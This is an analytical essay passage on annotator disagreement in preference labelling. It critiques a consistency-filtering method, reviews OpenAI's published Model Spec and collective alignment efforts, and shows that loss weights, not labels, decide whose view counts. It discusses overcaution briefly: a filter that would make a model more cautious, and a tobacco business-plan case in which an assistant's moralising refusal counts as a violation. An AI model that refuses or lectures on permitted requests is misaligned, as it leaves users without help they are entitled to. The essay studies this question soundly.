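Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how filtering would affect judgements of harm in PluriHarms. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator by dividing the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of a random set of their ratings of the same size. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

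Both figures appear to overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the gap in average rating between the half of annotators with lower ratios and the half with higher ones. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. An appendix counts the changed verdicts using simulated panels of five annotators. Dropping the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Dropping the more consistent half instead changed 11 verdicts, and the published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Some of these changes would probably occur after dropping a random half of the annotators too, since so many of the prompts are borderline.

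A more serious problem is that the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgements. Prompts within a theme vary in severity, and someone who distinguishes carefully between them will have a high variance. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A strict annotator rates them 80, 90, 95, 100 and 100, a permissive one rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, and both would give the same ratings a week later. The strict annotator's variance is 56 and the permissive annotator's is 1,170. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,200, their ratios are 0.05 and 0.98. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as indistinguishable from random grouping.

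This may explain much of the −0.65 correlation they found between a person's ratio and average harm rating. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but the ratio may be higher for permissive people even if they are no less consistent. Either way, the filter favours stricter annotators, so a developer who used it for quality control would make the model more cautious without intending to.

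Repeating questions is a fairer test, because strict and permissive people can both pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They leave open whether filtering or weighting people by consistency improves the resulting reward model. Even with a fair test, excluding everyone who wavers would give more influence to people with firm opinions, who may not represent the rest.

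### Settle the question outside the labels

A developer can also decide how the model should handle a contested question and publish the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this approach. A capable model can often work out the right behaviour without detailed rules when success can be measured objectively, as in mathematics, but intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. A public document helps outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and gives them something specific to criticise. Outsiders can't use a reward margin of 0.57 in either way, because it doesn't show who disagreed or why.

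The article, from March 2026, distinguishes hard rules from defaults that users or developers can change. For example, a model may adjust its tone to what a user seems to want, but should depart from truthfulness only on explicit instruction. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also committed the company to being open with ChatGPT users about its important rules and the reasons for them. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, OpenAI has since rearranged the document under five broad values, which include being honest, keeping harm low and doing what people actually intend.

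In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on subjects where values differ. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

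Participants judged answers individually, without deliberating or weighing principles against each other, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant. OpenAI focused on the preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so it learned where its document differed from a broadly shared view but not what to do when the public is divided.

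Written principles can also bring the conflict back, because they may contradict each other or allow several readings. Someone still has to decide which principle takes priority.

Deliberation might help with that decision. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by combining their written views into shared statements. Discussion also gives people who have no opinion time and arguments to form one, which addresses part of Ghafouri and colleagues' concern. But a real value conflict persists even when everyone has judged carefully. A group that still disagreed after discussion would need a vote or a compromise, and someone would have to decide who belonged to the group.

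### Three cases

These approaches conflict less in practice than in principle, because much depends on what people are disagreeing about.

| Approach | Factual error | Taste for brevity | Legal but contested request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule | Correct it | Set a standard length | Label as the rule requires |
| Keep the disagreement | Correct it | Keep both tastes | Decide and record the dissent |
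| Check for a preference | Correct it | Keep stable tastes | Keep stable views |
| Publish principles | Correct it | Set a default that users can change | Publish the decision and hear objections |

For the factual error, suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure flu, and 70% of annotators prefer a confident answer that they do. All four approaches would reject the majority's label on medical grounds. Neither counting votes nor testing consistency would reveal the mistake, since people who believe the claim will probably repeat it next month. The developer's rules also have to include the correct behaviour, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false premises. However, some apparent errors should be checked again, as with the two defensible dates for Malaysian independence.

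When people disagree about how long answers should be, neither side is wrong, and an assistant can give short answers to some users and long ones to others. Someone still has to choose a default for users who haven't stated a preference. Releasebot reports that in October 2026 OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance in the Model Spec. On the same day, it made GPT-6's chat responses more concise for free users and those on its Go plan, but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. Contradictory labels do little harm here, because a weak learned preference about length is a sensible default when tastes differ.

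The contested request is a harder case. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should write the plan, and a reply that emphasizes the need to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. An annotator who prefers that reply is expressing a real disagreement, not making a labeling error. As with lock-picking, tailoring answers to each user may not satisfy that annotator.

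Here the choice of approach affects the outcome. A developer with a rule in favour of helping will treat the objector's label as an error. A developer who keeps disagreement will record the label, whatever the assistant does. A developer who filters by the inconsistency ratio may find the remaining annotators more opposed to helping than the original group. None of the four approaches takes its answer directly from the share of votes. Röttger and colleagues need someone to write the guidelines, Xu and colleagues accept a binding decision with a recorded dissent, and OpenAI relies on internal review. Ghafouri and colleagues would apply pluralistic methods to the genuine preferences, but those methods also need a rule for choosing a response.

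### Why no loss function can decide whose view counts

Suppose one hundred people judge the tobacco request several times, explain their reasons and never change their answers. Seventy want the assistant to write the plan, and thirty want it to raise ethical objections first. The repeated judgements and stated reasons rule out error, which settles the statistical question for the developer and leaves only the moral one.

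Training minimizes a weighted sum of losses,

w₁L₁(m) + w₂L₂(m) + … + w₁₀₀L₁₀₀(m)

where Lᵢ(m) is the loss on person i's label at margin m, and wᵢ is the weight that the developer gives that person. With equal weights, the fitted margin is log(70/30), or 0.85 in favour of helping. If each objector counts double, the margin falls to 0.15, and if each counts triple, it becomes −0.25 and the assistant's preference reverses. All three results minimize their loss exactly, and all three use the same labels. Nothing in the labels determines the weights.

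Leaving the weights out does not avoid the choice. It gives every label equal influence, so people who label more pairs count for more.

The form of the loss also affects how much the minority counts, because the methods were designed for different purposes. On the same labels, the ordinary logistic loss gives a margin of 0.85. The sigmoid loss, or a correction that assumes a 30% flip rate, increases the margin without limit, so the thirty objectors have no effect on the final preference.

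Developers cannot use testing to choose among these methods either, because a test also needs labels. A model that always helps agrees with 70% of the whole group and with none of the objectors, so its score depends on whose labels the developer uses. If the weights were learned automatically, the developer would still have to choose what they should maximize, such as average satisfaction or the satisfaction of the worst-served group.

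Someone who mislabels a request by accident would want the label corrected, but the thirty objectors have judged the request several times and would refuse to change their labels. A developer may have good reasons to overrule them, such as respect for a user's freedom to run a legal business, but those reasons are moral, and the objectors can dispute them only if the developer states them openly.
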